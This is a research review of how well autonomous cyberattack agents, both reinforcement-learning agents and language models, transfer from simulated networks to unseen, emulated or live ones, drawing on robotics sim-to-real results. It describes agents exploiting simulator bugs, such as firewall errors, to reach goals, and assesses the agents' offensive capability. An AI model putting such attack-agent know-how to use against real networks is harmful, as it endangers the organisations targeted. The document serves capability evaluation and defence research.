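Recent simulators have done well on such tests. Some are neural networks trained to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reran a real-robot benchmark of eight policies in one of these and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated environments resembling real ones, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

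High correlations are easier to achieve when the policies differ a lot in skill. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) used a harder test, predicting which of two policies was better, and simulation was right in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, so choosing the wrong policy would have lowered the success rate by only five percentage points. But the simulated rates for those policies were 37.5% and 73.75%, so the simulator badly overestimated how good the second one was.

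The test conditions can also favour the simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but the starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. A simulator that ranks policies well under those conditions may not rank them well under unfamiliar ones.

### How far the analogy with cyberattack holds

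The strongest part of the analogy is that agents learn to take advantage of simulator errors. Sliding along walls worked because the simulator allowed a move that is impossible in reality. An agent trained in a simulated network may likewise come to depend on exploits that never fail, the kind of artefact Hicks and colleagues warn about. The navigation experiment shows that such an error can cause agents to be ranked in the wrong order, as well as inflate their scores.

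The comparison with robots overstates how hard it is to copy a real network. A physics simulator can only approximate friction, but an emulated network can run the same software as a real one. Much of the difference between a simulated network and a real one therefore exists because developers chose to save time. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that in board games and video games, a policy can train in "an exact replica of the testing conditions". An emulated network can come much closer to that than a physics simulator can.

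But copying a network accurately requires knowing its details. An organisation testing its own network can supply them, much as Swift's data came from the real track. An outside attacker usually can't see inside a network before breaking in. Accurately emulating a different network would still leave the gap between that network and the unseen target, as with CyGIL.

Differences between networks are also harder to adjust to than most differences between a simulator and a robot's surroundings. If friction is 10% lower than in the simulator, a robot can feel or see an object start to slip, and may only need to grip a little harder. But a vulnerability is usually either present or patched, and if the agent's only route depends on it, a patch can end the attack at that step.

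Domain randomization works most naturally with quantities that vary smoothly. A policy trained with slippery and sticky objects has a good chance of handling one in between, but a service is either patched or unpatched. Robots can struggle with this sort of difference too, as the rise in error from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm in Tobin and colleagues' experiment shows. The contrast between robots and cyberattack agents isn't absolute, however. Dropping a cube ends a robot's trial, just as a patch can end an attack, and a network with several ways in gives an agent other chances.

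The analogy between robots and cyberattack agents is weakest when it comes to defenders. Friction doesn't change because a robot has learned to cope with it, whereas a security team that notices an intruder may disconnect a machine or reset passwords to stop the attack. Some robots do deal with people, but Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with fixed patterns of movement, and that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how they behave. Even Swift, which raced against human pilots, took no account of its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from colliding with the other drone. The pilots were also trying to finish first, not to find and block whatever Swift was doing. Robot results therefore probably overstate how well cyberattack agents trained in simulation would perform against a well-defended network.

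Robotics shows that poor transfer can improve. Policies trained in simulation now control robots that walk outdoors and drones that beat champion human pilots, so one can't assume that an attack agent will fail on a real network just because it learned in a simulator. But progress has been uneven, and success in walking did not bring success in handling cloth. Transfer for attack agents could improve as it did for walking, or lag as it has for cloth.

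The robot results also don't provide an estimate for networks. The drop from 40.5 successes to 13.3 in the block experiment was measured with one hand, one simulator and one task, and even that hand gave very different results after some modifications. Similarly, a developer could use a simulator that ranked attack agents perfectly to pick the better of two, but someone judging the danger to a hospital needs to know whether either agent could break in, which a ranking doesn't show.

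## Reinforcement-learning attackers on simulated networks they have not seen

A few research groups have measured how attack agents' performance changes on unfamiliar networks by training them on some simulated networks and testing them on others. Such tests are still uncommon. Ondřej and colleagues list 11 earlier studies of attacking and defending agents. Only eight fully tested agents on networks absent from training, and five of those gave numerical results.

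In a March 2026 experiment, the new network differed from the training networks only in its addresses.

### The same network with new addresses

The experiment uses the 11-machine company network in NetSecGame. An agent starts in control of a randomly chosen office computer. It wins if, within 100 steps, it copies certain data from a server to a machine outside the company. No defender tries to stop it. Ondřej and colleagues made six versions of the network that differ only in their addresses, used five for training and kept the sixth for testing. A drop in success on the sixth therefore can't be caused by a harder network.

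The table shows how often each kind of agent won and the main help it had.

| Agent | Win rate on training networks | Win rate on held-out network | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.0% | None |
| DDQN, which sees addresses | 100% | 0% | Pretrained text encoder, list of all actions, extra rewards |
| DQN, two versions | 35–37% during training | 2–3% | Hand-picked features |
| Reptile | Not given | 2.8% | Hand-picked features, practice on the held-out network |
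| MAML | 35–42% late in training | 40.0% | Hand-picked features, practice on the held-out network |
| Role-based | Not given | 65.5% | Handwritten rules, extra rewards |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2% (one network) | 51.6% | Large language model, smaller models trained on its past attacks |
| ReAct | No training | 95.1% | Large language model, written instructions |

The DQN and DDQN agents are value-learning agents. For each action *a* available in state *s*, they estimate the total future reward they can expect from taking it and acting well afterwards:

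Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The DDQN agent received its observations as text, including the addresses. A small pretrained language model turned the text into a list of numbers, which the agent used to estimate the value of each action. To find out why the agent failed, Ondřej and colleagues took situations from the same network under four address ranges and plotted the resulting numbers, which formed four separate clusters. Changing the addresses in a situation the agent had already seen therefore gave it numbers unlike those it had trained on.

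Another possible cause is that the new addresses may have changed which of the agent's outputs went with which machine. The agent had a fixed set of outputs, one for each possible action, and each action applied to a particular machine. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the text encoder.

The fall from 100% to 0% is also less certain than it looks. Ondřej and colleagues report that the DDQN agent won every episode on all five training networks, but in a later analysis of its behaviour they write that its win rate on one of them was zero. One possible explanation is that the agent trained on the networks one after another, mastering each in turn and then forgetting the earlier ones. If so, it failed on networks it had seen as well as on the new one, and the real gap was much smaller than 100 points.

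### Memorised addresses are not the whole cause

The two DQN agents never saw addresses. They described each possible action with 12 numbers, such as how many services the target was known to run and what share of the known machines the agent controlled. None of these numbers should change when the addresses do. Yet the agents did worse on the sixth network than on the other five, winning only 2 to 3% of the time, less often than an agent acting at random. This suggests that memorising addresses is not the only problem.

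Ondřej and colleagues conclude that these agents struggle to generalise even without address information. But some of their other results suggest the agents hadn't learned the task properly in the first place.

In separate runs, the same kinds of agent trained and were tested on the same network. They won 25% and 35% of test episodes, depending on the version, compared with 48% and 52% in the final stage of training. During training an agent sometimes acts at random, but in the test it always takes the action it estimates to be best. If its estimates are poor, it may repeat a useless action until time runs out, and a random move can break the loop. So when an agent's win rate falls from 37% in training to 2% on a new network, part of the drop may come from switching off the random moves.

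The behavioural analysis is consistent with this. After training on five networks, one of the two DQN agents apparently did worse than random even on a training network, with a win rate similar to its rate on the held-out network. In that case, there was almost no gap between the two because the agent did badly on both.

The difficulty seems to have been training on several networks. The five-network agents did far worse than the single-network agents, despite having 5,000 training episodes rather than 1,000. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a different simulator. A DQN agent could solve one arrangement of a small network, but when DQN was trained on two arrangements, none of the 384 agents reached an acceptable reward, even when tested on those same two arrangements. These agents did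 see where each machine sat in the network, so the cause may be different. But in both cases, a low score on a new network could easily be mistaken for a failure to transfer when the agent had never learned to handle more than one network.

### How much help each agent had

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) aims to produce a starting policy that a few rounds of further training can adapt to a new task. The MAML agent used the same 12 numbers as the DQN agents but won 40% of the time on the held-out network.

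It did so after 150 practice episodes on that network, so this is test-time adaptation, not zero-shot transfer. With up to 100 steps per episode, the practice could have involved 15,000 actions, with a reset after every episode, and an attacker could not practise that way on a live network.

The practice doesn't fully explain the agent's advantage either. MAML had 100,000 training episodes, 20 times as many as DQN. Reptile, a simpler method with the same inputs, adaptation procedure and amount of training, won only 2.8% of the time, so being allowed to adapt was evidently not enough. MAML succeeded about as often on the new network as it had late in its training, so its main weakness was that it wasn't very good at the task anywhere.

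The role-based agent, which Ondřej and colleagues call conceptual, replaces each address with a description, such as "a machine that offers a particular service". It won an average of 65.5% of the time over 100 repeats of the test. Reinforcement-learning agents' win rates on the same network therefore ranged from 0% to 65.5%. The conceptual agent also used handwritten rules to remove pointless actions and trained for about 331,000 episodes.

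Even without the addresses, the role-based agent may still have done worse on the new network than on the training networks. Four of its five training runs stopped because it reached a 95% win rate in evaluation. If those evaluations used the training networks, its win rate was about 30 percentage points lower on the new one. When several machines fit the same description, the agent usually picks one at random, which can waste steps, but it would have done this on the training networks too.

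The ReAct agent, a language model with written instructions and a short record of its recent actions, won 250 of 263 episodes. In 12 of its 13 losses, it used up its allowance of invalid actions. Any win-or-lose test with a 95.1% success rate has a standard deviation of about 22 points, because √(0.951 × 0.049) ≈ 0.22. The ±22 points printed beside the agent's win rate is therefore not a sign that it is sensitive to chance, contrary to Ondřej and colleagues' interpretation. The standard error of the average is about 1.3 points.

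Using just one held-out network creates a larger uncertainty. ReAct had no training on any of the six versions, yet its win rate varied substantially across the five training networks. A different choice of held-out addresses might therefore have given a noticeably different score, and running more episodes on the same network wouldn't reveal this.

In LLM-BERT, a language model analyses the situation, and smaller models trained on records of ReAct's attacks choose the action. It won almost as often on the held-out network (51.6%) as on a training network (52.2%). But it won far less often than ReAct, and its average episode was longer on the held-out network, at 58 steps instead of 40.

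Ondřej and colleagues didn't match the agents' computing, training or privileges, so they caution against attributing the differences between agents to any single component. Their results show that a change of addresses can coincide with complete failure, but not that reinforcement learning caused the failure or that language models would keep the same advantage over an RL agent with equal help.

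### Networks with different connections

Changing a network's addresses doesn't change the route to the target. Simon and colleagues also changed the routes, by generating simulated networks with 16, 26 or 40 machines and varying the probability that one subnet can reach another. This connection density ranged from 4% to 20% on the 26-machine networks. The task is usually shorter in a sparse network, where many machines are out of the attacker's reach, than in a dense one, where most are reachable.

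The experiment used five densities for each network size. Each agent trained at one density and was then tested zero-shot at all five, on 50 networks per density. Two of the densities never appeared in any agent's training. An agent solved a network if it gained the required access to every sensitive machine.

They also compared four ways of selecting training networks. Domain randomization generated a new network for each episode. The other three methods kept a store of networks and returned to those where the agent seemed to have the most room to improve. ACCEL, one of these three methods, also made small changes to the stored networks.

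Neither the density nor the selection method mattered much on 16-machine networks, but the differences were very large on 26-machine networks. There, at the highest training density, agents with memory solved about 19% of the test networks if they trained with domain randomization and more than 90% if they trained with any of the other methods. All the methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, although Simon and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each one.

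The 19% averages results over all five densities, including the one used in training, so it only partly measures performance on unseen conditions. It may mostly reflect a failure to learn. Simon and colleagues suggest that agents do better when they start with short, easy tasks and build up to harder ones. At the highest density, domain randomization gives agents mostly hard networks from the start, and an agent that never learns to solve those has little skill to transfer.

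This explanation fits a more surprising result. On both 26- and 40-machine networks, the agents trained at the lowest density did best at every test density. They beat agents trained on dense networks even when the test networks were dense. An evaluator who assumed that agents are most dangerous to networks like those they trained on would have underestimated these agents.

How much a selection method helped also depended on network size. ACCEL was among the methods that scored above 90% on 26-machine networks, but on 40-machine networks at the highest training density, ACCEL agents with memory scored about 31%. The other two methods that reuse networks scored about 72% and 55%.

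Some agents struggled with large networks even when the density did not change. In a separate test on 40-machine networks, PPO agents trained with domain randomization solved only about 15% of new networks at their training density, while agents using another algorithm, PQN, solved about 37%. Simon and colleagues say neither result amounts to a meaningful policy. Both scores would have to improve a great deal before transfer to different kinds of network became the main obstacle.

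The software prevented the agents from choosing exploits that didn't match the target's operating system and vulnerable software. They wouldn't have this help on an unfamiliar live network, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well an agent could work out for itself which exploits apply.

How much worse an agent performs on unseen networks depends on its whole training set-up, including its inputs, its learning algorithm and the networks it practised on. Changing only how researchers select the practice networks, while keeping the algorithm and training density fixed, can move an agent from failing most tests to passing nearly all of them. A low score is therefore good evidence that one agent is limited, but it isn't evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

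### When the gap almost disappears

A small gap can also depend on the choice of test networks. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained an attack agent on 15 simulated networks and tested it on 15 others. Its average score was −288 on the training networks and −301 on the new ones. Scores closer to zero are better, and an agent that chose steps at random averaged −736 on the new networks.

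A study that finds no difference between two averages may have been too small to detect one. Nyberg and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which tests whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researchers choose. They found statistically significant evidence that the difference was less than 30 points (p = 0.013). The observed drop of 13 points is also small compared with the agent's 435-point advantage over random choice.

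But the test networks closely resembled the training networks. All 30 consisted of machines selected from the same 37-machine network, and the same machines were more likely to appear each time. The researchers couldn't derive the machines' vulnerabilities from their data, so they assumed that every machine had one. An agent could therefore rely on the same kinds of weakness in every network. The result shows that the agent coped with different combinations of familiar machines, but it is little evidence of how the agent would perform on networks built by a different organisation.

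The score also measures efficiency more than success, because each run continued until the agent had reached all of its goals, and the agent lost points for the steps it took. An agent with limited steps or an active defender might show a gap that this score doesn't capture.

Becker and colleagues obtained another apparently strong result with A3C, an algorithm that trains several copies of an agent in parallel. They placed four machines in all 24 possible orders. In the simulator, changing the order was equivalent to changing the machines' addresses. The agent needed 12, 18 and 20 training arrangements in the three attack scenarios before it could solve all 24.

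This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because some of the "unseen" arrangements may have had exact copies in the training set. In the scenarios that needed 12 and 18 arrangements, two of the four machines were identical empty placeholders. Swapping them makes no difference, so there were only 12 distinct arrangements, each appearing twice.

The remaining scenario had 24 distinct arrangements, and the agent had to train on 20 of them before it could solve the other four. When an agent failed a test, Becker and colleagues moved an arrangement from the test set into the training set and trained again. The agents never trained on the final test arrangements, but results on those arrangements helped determine when the experiment stopped. This makes the successful result look better than a single test on untouched networks would.

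Still, the A3C agent coped with rearranged machines in a simulator where DQN couldn't learn two arrangements at once, which is another reason not to assume that every algorithm will fail where one does.

### Evidence from defending agents

Defending agents face a related problem, and researchers have tested them on altered networks for longer than they have attacking agents. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered six agents in a public competition to defend a simulated company network. They then altered the network in three ways and tested the agents without retraining them.

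The first column of scores below comes from the original network. The next two come from networks where the researchers swapped the identities and software of some machines, and the last from a network with extra routes for the attacker. A perfect score is zero.

| Defending agent | Original | Swapped office computers | Swapped servers | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 policies that vote | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
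| One policy trained in stages | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| One tuned policy | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |
| Separate policies for action and target | −120 | −177 | −256 | −117 |

The agents' observations were fixed lists of facts about particular machines, so swapping those machines misled the agents. The agent that performed best on the original network did much worse than the tuned policy when the office computers changed. Similar reversals occurred in the robot navigation experiment.

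Percentages make the losses look worse than they are. Across all six agents and three altered networks, the changes ranged from a 2% improvement to a 213% decline, but the agents' original scores were close to zero, so a modest number of extra penalty points produced a large percentage. A simple rule that restored machines scored −824 on the original network and doing nothing scored −3,112, and both scores changed by only a few per cent on the altered networks. The learned agents therefore kept most of their advantage over these crude defences, even after their worst declines.

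Wolk and colleagues think adding routes is a more realistic change than swapping machines, since defenders usually know something about the machines they protect. Outside attackers often lack that knowledge, so the harsher tests, with swapped machines, may better predict how an attack agent would perform. This inference is tentative because defending and attacking agents see different things and have different goals.

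Agents can also do worse against an unfamiliar opponent. Wolk and colleagues introduced an attacker that wasted moves by attacking machines it already controlled. Their simple baseline defences did better against it than against the original attacker, but five of the six learned defenders did worse. Similarly, the defenders that Nyberg and colleagues trained against simple attackers did much worse against their RL attacker. That attacker had trained without a defender but still reached more of its goals than the simple attackers did. The NetSecGame and NASimJax tests included no active defender, so they don't show how an unfamiliar opponent affects an attacker.

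Unseen networks can also be easier or harder than the training networks, so a gap between training and test results is difficult to interpret. In *Defending the unknown*, Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023) trained defenders on artificial networks and tested them on simulated copies of parts of a real network. The penalty roughly doubled on the 22-machine network and rose from about 300 points to 1,000 on the 60-machine network, but fell from about 4,500 to 1,500 on the 55-machine network.

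The agent may have improved because the realistic network was easier to defend, so the improvement probably doesn't mean that it defended unfamiliar networks better. The realistic network had 54 connections, compared with 730 in the training network, where the agent had done little better than random. Comparing it with an agent trained on the realistic network would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difference in difficulty.

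Acuto and colleagues describe the overall loss of performance as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty that more than tripled on the largest network. Their agents also couldn't operate at all on a network with a different number of machines, because each agent had a fixed set of possible actions. More training on networks of the same size wouldn't remove this limit, which comes from the agents' design.

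### How far the tests reach

These results can't be averaged into a typical gap between attack agents' performance on training networks and on unseen ones, because the studies measured different things. Ondřej and colleagues counted wins, Simon and colleagues counted solved networks, and Nyberg and colleagues measured efficiency. Their test networks also differed from the training networks in different ways. For example, a 13-point loss of reward on reassembled networks can't be converted directly into a win rate on a network with new addresses.

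The number of test networks matters as well as the number of attacks. NetSecGame agents faced hundreds of episodes on one held-out network, which is enough to estimate their success there fairly precisely, but not to estimate how success varies among networks. The NASimJax tests used many more networks, but all of them came from one generator. At each network size, only the connection density changed, while the average number of vulnerable services and the proportion of sensitive machines stayed fixed.

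The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Ondřej and colleagues tested one kind of change in one company scenario. They call for more held-out address ranges and tests in other environments. Simon and colleagues restrict their claims about transfer to changes in connection density. They also note that the proportion of networks solved does not measure stealth or the quality of an attack.

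The attack agents discussed here were tested only in simulators. Nyberg and colleagues based their simulated networks on data from an emulated one, but left testing on the emulated network for later work. Simon and colleagues also treat transfer to emulated networks, real company networks and defended networks as a separate question. For defence agents too, *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes generalising from simulated environments to real ones as a central challenge.

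## From simulated networks to emulated ones

An attack agent that copes with new simulated networks may still fail when its actions run on real software. Four projects from 2023 and 2024 tested attack agents on emulated machines after training at least some of them in simulation. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and much of that difference depended on how well the simulator matched the test machines.

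### What a network simulator leaves out

In most simulators, every action takes one step, however long it would take on a real machine. *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, 2024) timed the same actions in NASim, a penetration testing simulator, and in PenGym, which runs them on virtual machines. Scanning a machine for services took about two millionths of a second in NASim and half a second in PenGym. The slowest action in PenGym took 68 seconds. If every step reduces an agent's reward by the same amount, the agent has no reason to prefer fast actions, so it may learn a plan that has few steps but takes a long time. On a working network, a machine may restart or a user may log off before the plan is finished.

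Simulators also treat failure too simply. NASim checks a few conditions and then draws a random number to decide whether an exploit works, so one exploit works 90% of the time and another 60%. If each attempt has a 60% chance, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so retrying is a good strategy in the simulator. On a real network, retrying helps if the connection dropped, but not if someone has patched the service, because every attempt will fail.

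An action can also achieve more or less than it does in the simulator. Nguyen found that one exploit gave full control of the emulated machines, although it gave only an ordinary user's access in NASim. This difference helped the attacker, but an exploit that gave less access than in NASim would leave an agent without the access its next step requires.

Simulators return cleaner information than real tools, whose text output may be incomplete or ambiguous. In NASim, a successful exploit revealed the target's operating system and all its services, even if the agent had never scanned for them. An agent trained this way can skip scans it would need elsewhere. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with NASimEmu, which doesn't handle cases where a scan can't distinguish two versions of a service. If only one version is vulnerable, the agent may act on a wrong observation, which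 its training won't have prepared it for.

None of the four projects reports a test, simulated or emulated, in which a defender tried to detect or stop the agent. NASimEmu's simulator can include decoy machines that reduce the agent's reward if it attacks them, but not a defender who reacts. Without a defender, a conspicuous action is penalized no more than a discreet one, and a policy that repeats failed attacks can score well. Testing that policy on an emulated network without defenders wouldn't reveal the weakness.

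### Translating between the policy and the network

A policy trained in a simulator can't operate a real machine directly, so other software has to turn its choices into commands and the results into the kind of observation it saw in training. Hicks and colleagues count errors in this translation as part of the "modelling gap". Their analysis draws on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, so it rests more on experience than on experiments. It concerns defending agents, but attack agents need the same kind of translation.

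Timing is one source of error. Many simulators make the attacker, the defender and ordinary users take turns, whereas on a real network they all act at once. A policy trained on turns may rely on the network staying the same between its observation and its next action. The result of an action can also arrive after the agent has taken another, and the software may then link it to the wrong action.

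When a simulator combines many techniques into a single action, the policy never learns to choose among them. On an emulated network, the translation software has to choose instead, so the score partly measures the quality of that software.

Observations can also omit information the agent needs. In NASimEmu, a scan that finds no new machines leaves the observation unchanged. An agent without memory can't tell that it has already done the scan, so it may repeat it. The two agents that Janisch and colleagues tested had no memory.

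Many simulators end the episode once the agent has reached every target. A real network gives no such signal, and an attacker may not know how many targets there are. Janisch and colleagues therefore removed the signal from NASimEmu. But their agents couldn't decide when to stop, so in the experiments the researchers ended each attack after 20 steps.

### Results on emulated machines

The table shows what happened when agents moved to emulated machines. Li and colleagues used the CyGIL system to compare simulated and emulated training, and Zhou and colleagues built the GAP system around varied training environments.

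| Test | Emulated targets | New to the agent? | Success before the move | Success on emulated machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyGIL | One network of 9 machines | No | Learned the best attack, with some erratic scores | Best attack in every run, over 50 runs |
| NASimEmu | One network of 8 machines | New details, probably a familiar layout | No success rate given | Reached a target in the one run reported |
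| PenGym, original simulator | One network of 16 machines | No | 100% | 2% or 0%, depending on the algorithm |
| PenGym, corrected simulator | The same network | No | 100% | 100% |
| GAP | 60 single machines | Altered versions of familiar machines | No success rate given | 83–92% |

CyGIL and PenGym measured the sim-to-real gap, because they kept the network the same and changed only whether it was simulated or emulated. GAP also changed the machines, so its test combined the sim-to-real gap with the unseen-network gap. Separating the two requires success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar networks, each in simulation and in emulation. None of the projects published all four rates.

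### A few wrong rules

The worst results came from the original version of NASim. Nguyen trained five agents with each of two learning algorithms. On the simulated 16-machine network, all ten succeeded on every attempt. On the emulated version of the same network, the five agents trained with one algorithm succeeded once in 50 attempts (ten per agent), and the five trained with the other never succeeded.

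The trained agents had up to 2,000 steps per attempt. A program that tried every possible action needed 681 steps and succeeded every time on the same emulated network. The trained agents were therefore much worse than a method that involved no learning.

Nguyen traced the problem to mistakes in NASim's rules. The simulated firewall failed to block some attacks from the internet, and scans revealed services that the firewall should have hidden. A machine could also launch a remote attack on itself. Agents learned routes that depended on these mistakes, much as the simulated robots in Kadian and colleagues' experiment learned to slide along walls.

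After Nguyen corrected the rules, newly trained agents succeeded in every attempt on the emulated network. They took an average of 26 steps with one algorithm and 31 with the other. Agents trained on the emulated network took 25 and 23, so training there still helped slightly. But most of the original failure came from a few specific errors, which suggests that a large sim-to-real gap can sometimes be easy to remove once someone finds its cause.

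The drop in performance also varied between networks. On a three-machine network, agents trained in the original simulator did about as well on emulated machines as in simulation. On an eight-machine network, they averaged about 21 steps in simulation and 214 on emulated machines. A developer who had tested agents only on the smallest network could have concluded that the simulator was sound.

*PenGym*, an earlier paper by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, reported a difference even on the smallest network. Agents trained on emulated machines needed 7.72 steps on average, compared with 11.95 for agents trained in simulation. In Nguyen's later preliminary tests, both kinds of agent took seven steps on the emulated version of that network.

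The 100% success rate after the corrections is less impressive because PenGym's emulated network was unusually predictable. Nguyen set the simulated exploits to work almost every time because exploits didn't fail on the emulated machines. To save time, PenGym also stored the result of each successful action and reused it if the agent repeated the action. It also gave the agent the same information about operating systems and services that NASim provided after an exploit. Each of these choices made the two environments more alike, so a gap in the agent's performance between them was less likely.

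The agents were also tested on the same layout they had trained on, and Nguyen corrected the simulator to make it behave like PenGym. This was a reasonable way to find errors, but it doesn't show whether the corrected simulator would match a network it hadn't been compared with.

### When the simulator copies the test network

CyGIL's agent was tested on the same emulated network whose records were used to build the simulator. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes the result as "full transferability to the emulated 'real' network". In the final test, the agent carried out the best known attack in all 50 runs.

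The simulator works by counting. Suppose the agent observes *o*, takes action *a* and then observes *o′*. The simulated probability of that result is

P(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a)

where N(o, a) is the number of times the log records action *a* after observation *o*, and N(o, a, o′) is the number of those times that led to *o′*. If an action succeeded in 80 of 100 recorded attempts, it succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator.

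With enough records, the simulated probabilities must come close to those of the emulated network. A policy that stays within well-recorded situations should then perform about equally well in both, so the method's design removes much of the sim-to-real gap. The agent's success on the emulated network is therefore less surprising than failure would have been, but it does show that the records were good enough and the training worked.

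The counts don't show how a network that isn't in the log would respond. If an agent tries an action with no recorded result, the simulator usually assumes that nothing changes.

Getting that record took a lot of access to the emulated network. Ten days of random actions there did not produce a good enough simulator. Records from an agent that was learning to attack the network did, but collecting them took about as long as training an agent there from scratch. The developers later reduced this to roughly a day and a half by alternating between the simulator and the emulated network, but the agent still had to practise on the network it would be tested on.

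The method may suit an organisation that wants to test its own network repeatedly, at least until the network changes. The 50 successful runs are very weak evidence about how dangerous the agent would be to a hospital it has never encountered.

CyGIL also shows that simulator errors can make agents look worse than they are. The log included crashes and resets of the virtual machines, which appeared more often in simulated tests than on the emulated network. Some policies therefore got erratic scores in simulation but performed the best attack every time on the emulated machines. For this reason, Li and colleagues advise against relying on simulated tests alone.

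In a 2026 study of defending agents, by contrast, Nyberg and colleagues trained in a simulator partly so that they could reserve their only emulated network for testing how well the agents generalised. A developer with a single emulated network can use it to make the simulator more accurate or keep it for a fairer test, but using it for both weakens the test.

### When the machines change too

The NASimEmu test came closer to using an unfamiliar target, but it was a single run. Janisch and colleagues trained an agent on two types of small simulated network, then put it on an emulated network with eight target machines, a router and the attacker's own machine. The agent broke into several machines and reached sensitive data within 17 steps, a few of which were pointless.

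The paper gives conflicting accounts of how new this network was. The main text describes it as a fresh example of one of the two types used in training, with the same division into subnets but randomly chosen details. An appendix describes it as a third type, with an extra subnet, that the agent had not trained on. The command at the top of the published log specifies the training type, and the authors attribute one of the agent's choices to its familiarity with the layout, both of which support the main text. The test therefore probably combined a small change of network with the move from simulation to emulation.

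When connections dropped or exploits misfired, the agent recovered by repeating the action. Janisch and colleagues explain that a failed action doesn't change what the agent observes, so the policy usually makes the same choice again. This worked because the failures were temporary. The agent didn't diagnose them, and the same behavior could leave it stuck on a machine where the exploit will never work.

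The experiment, which Janisch and colleagues call "qualitative", shows that an agent trained in their simulator can attack real software. But one run is too few to estimate how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds only half the time would have an even chance of producing the same result.

The researchers tested unfamiliar network layouts separately, in simulation. Two kinds of neural network performed similarly on the types of computer network they had trained on, but on new types, the one that could handle any number of machines did better. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison on emulated networks, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold on real software.

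Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test, but on single machines, so the agents never had to navigate a network. They took 20 virtual machines, each with a different known vulnerability, and made three altered versions of each. The altered versions kept the vulnerability but differed in details such as open ports and operating system version.

Agents trained with two existing methods performed well on the machines they had trained on and much worse on the altered versions. Those trained with PPO succeeded on 44% of the altered machines, and those trained with April, an earlier system from the same group, on 14%. Agents trained with GAP, which added training on simulated variations of each machine, succeeded on 83% to 92%, depending on how many variations it used. These are averages over three training runs.

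The PPO and April agents trained and were tested on virtual machines, so the low scores aren't evidence of a sim-to-real gap. Training on real software did not prevent the failure here or in Hürten and colleagues' traffic classifier, which counts against the idea that more realistic training would be enough.

GAP's result is better evidence of transfer than CyGIL's, because the test machines differed from those in training. But the differences were of the same kinds as in training, such as changed ports and software versions. Each agent also needed only the vulnerability it had already learned to exploit. In principle, a policy that ignored the altered details and always chose the same exploit could have done very well. The 92% therefore shows that the agents could usually cope with such changes, but not that they could find a suitable weakness on an unfamiliar machine.

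When a machine had a different vulnerability, Zhou and colleagues trained the agents further on it, so this was test-time adaptation. GAP agents took about 2,430 seconds to train, compared with 4,045 for agents that started from scratch. Earlier training helped, but the GAP agents still needed a great deal of practice on the target. Zhou and colleagues describe their test machines as "somewhat idealized" and say they left out complications such as decoy systems.

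### What followed, and the lack of live tests

Later work has mostly added better simulated tests. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) focuses on agents that must discover a network's properties, and the NetSecGame and NASimJax experiments of 2026 also took place in simulation. Researchers still use simulation partly because it is fast, according to Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*. One of Saika and colleagues' research questions in October 2026 was whether transfer is still possible when an agent can see only part of its target, as on an emulated or real network.

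No published study appears to have tested a specialised RL attacker on a live network. CyGIL's developers say their system can run on a real network, but their experiment ran the whole network on one laptop. Zhou and colleagues chose virtual machines to avoid unpredictable effects on real ones. AlphaGalileo's press release *Towards a Safe Society 5.0* says that agents trained in PenGym did better "in real networks", but these were also virtual machines in a cyber range.

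Companies or armed forces may have run live tests without publishing them. Few organisations would run an experimental attacker on systems they need, so the lack of published results isn't evidence that the agents would fail. But without published results, any claim about how these agents would perform on a live network is an extrapolation from tests on virtual machines that nobody was defending.

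The nearest precedent comes from cyber defence. Hicks and colleagues describe a UK government programme that moved a defending agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test system with both physical hardware and virtual machines. The programme had some success, but only after significant engineering work to handle differences between the two environments.

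## Language-model agents on purpose-built cyber ranges

Unlike most specialised RL agents, a general-purpose language model can work on an emulated network without first training in a simulator, so it doesn't learn the simulator's errors. It types commands and reads the results much as a person would. But the network is still new to it, and the best evidence on how well models handle unfamiliar networks comes from cyber ranges that evaluators built to test them.

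### Two ranges without defenders

AISI had two such ranges in early 2026. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) used them to test seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to taking full control. The other, Cooling Tower, takes seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery. Both were small and undefended, and AISI had left a weak path in each for the models to find.

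The agents got further when they had more computing to spend. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each attempt had a limited number of them. Progress rose log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b differ from model to model. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off. Whoever runs the agent can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

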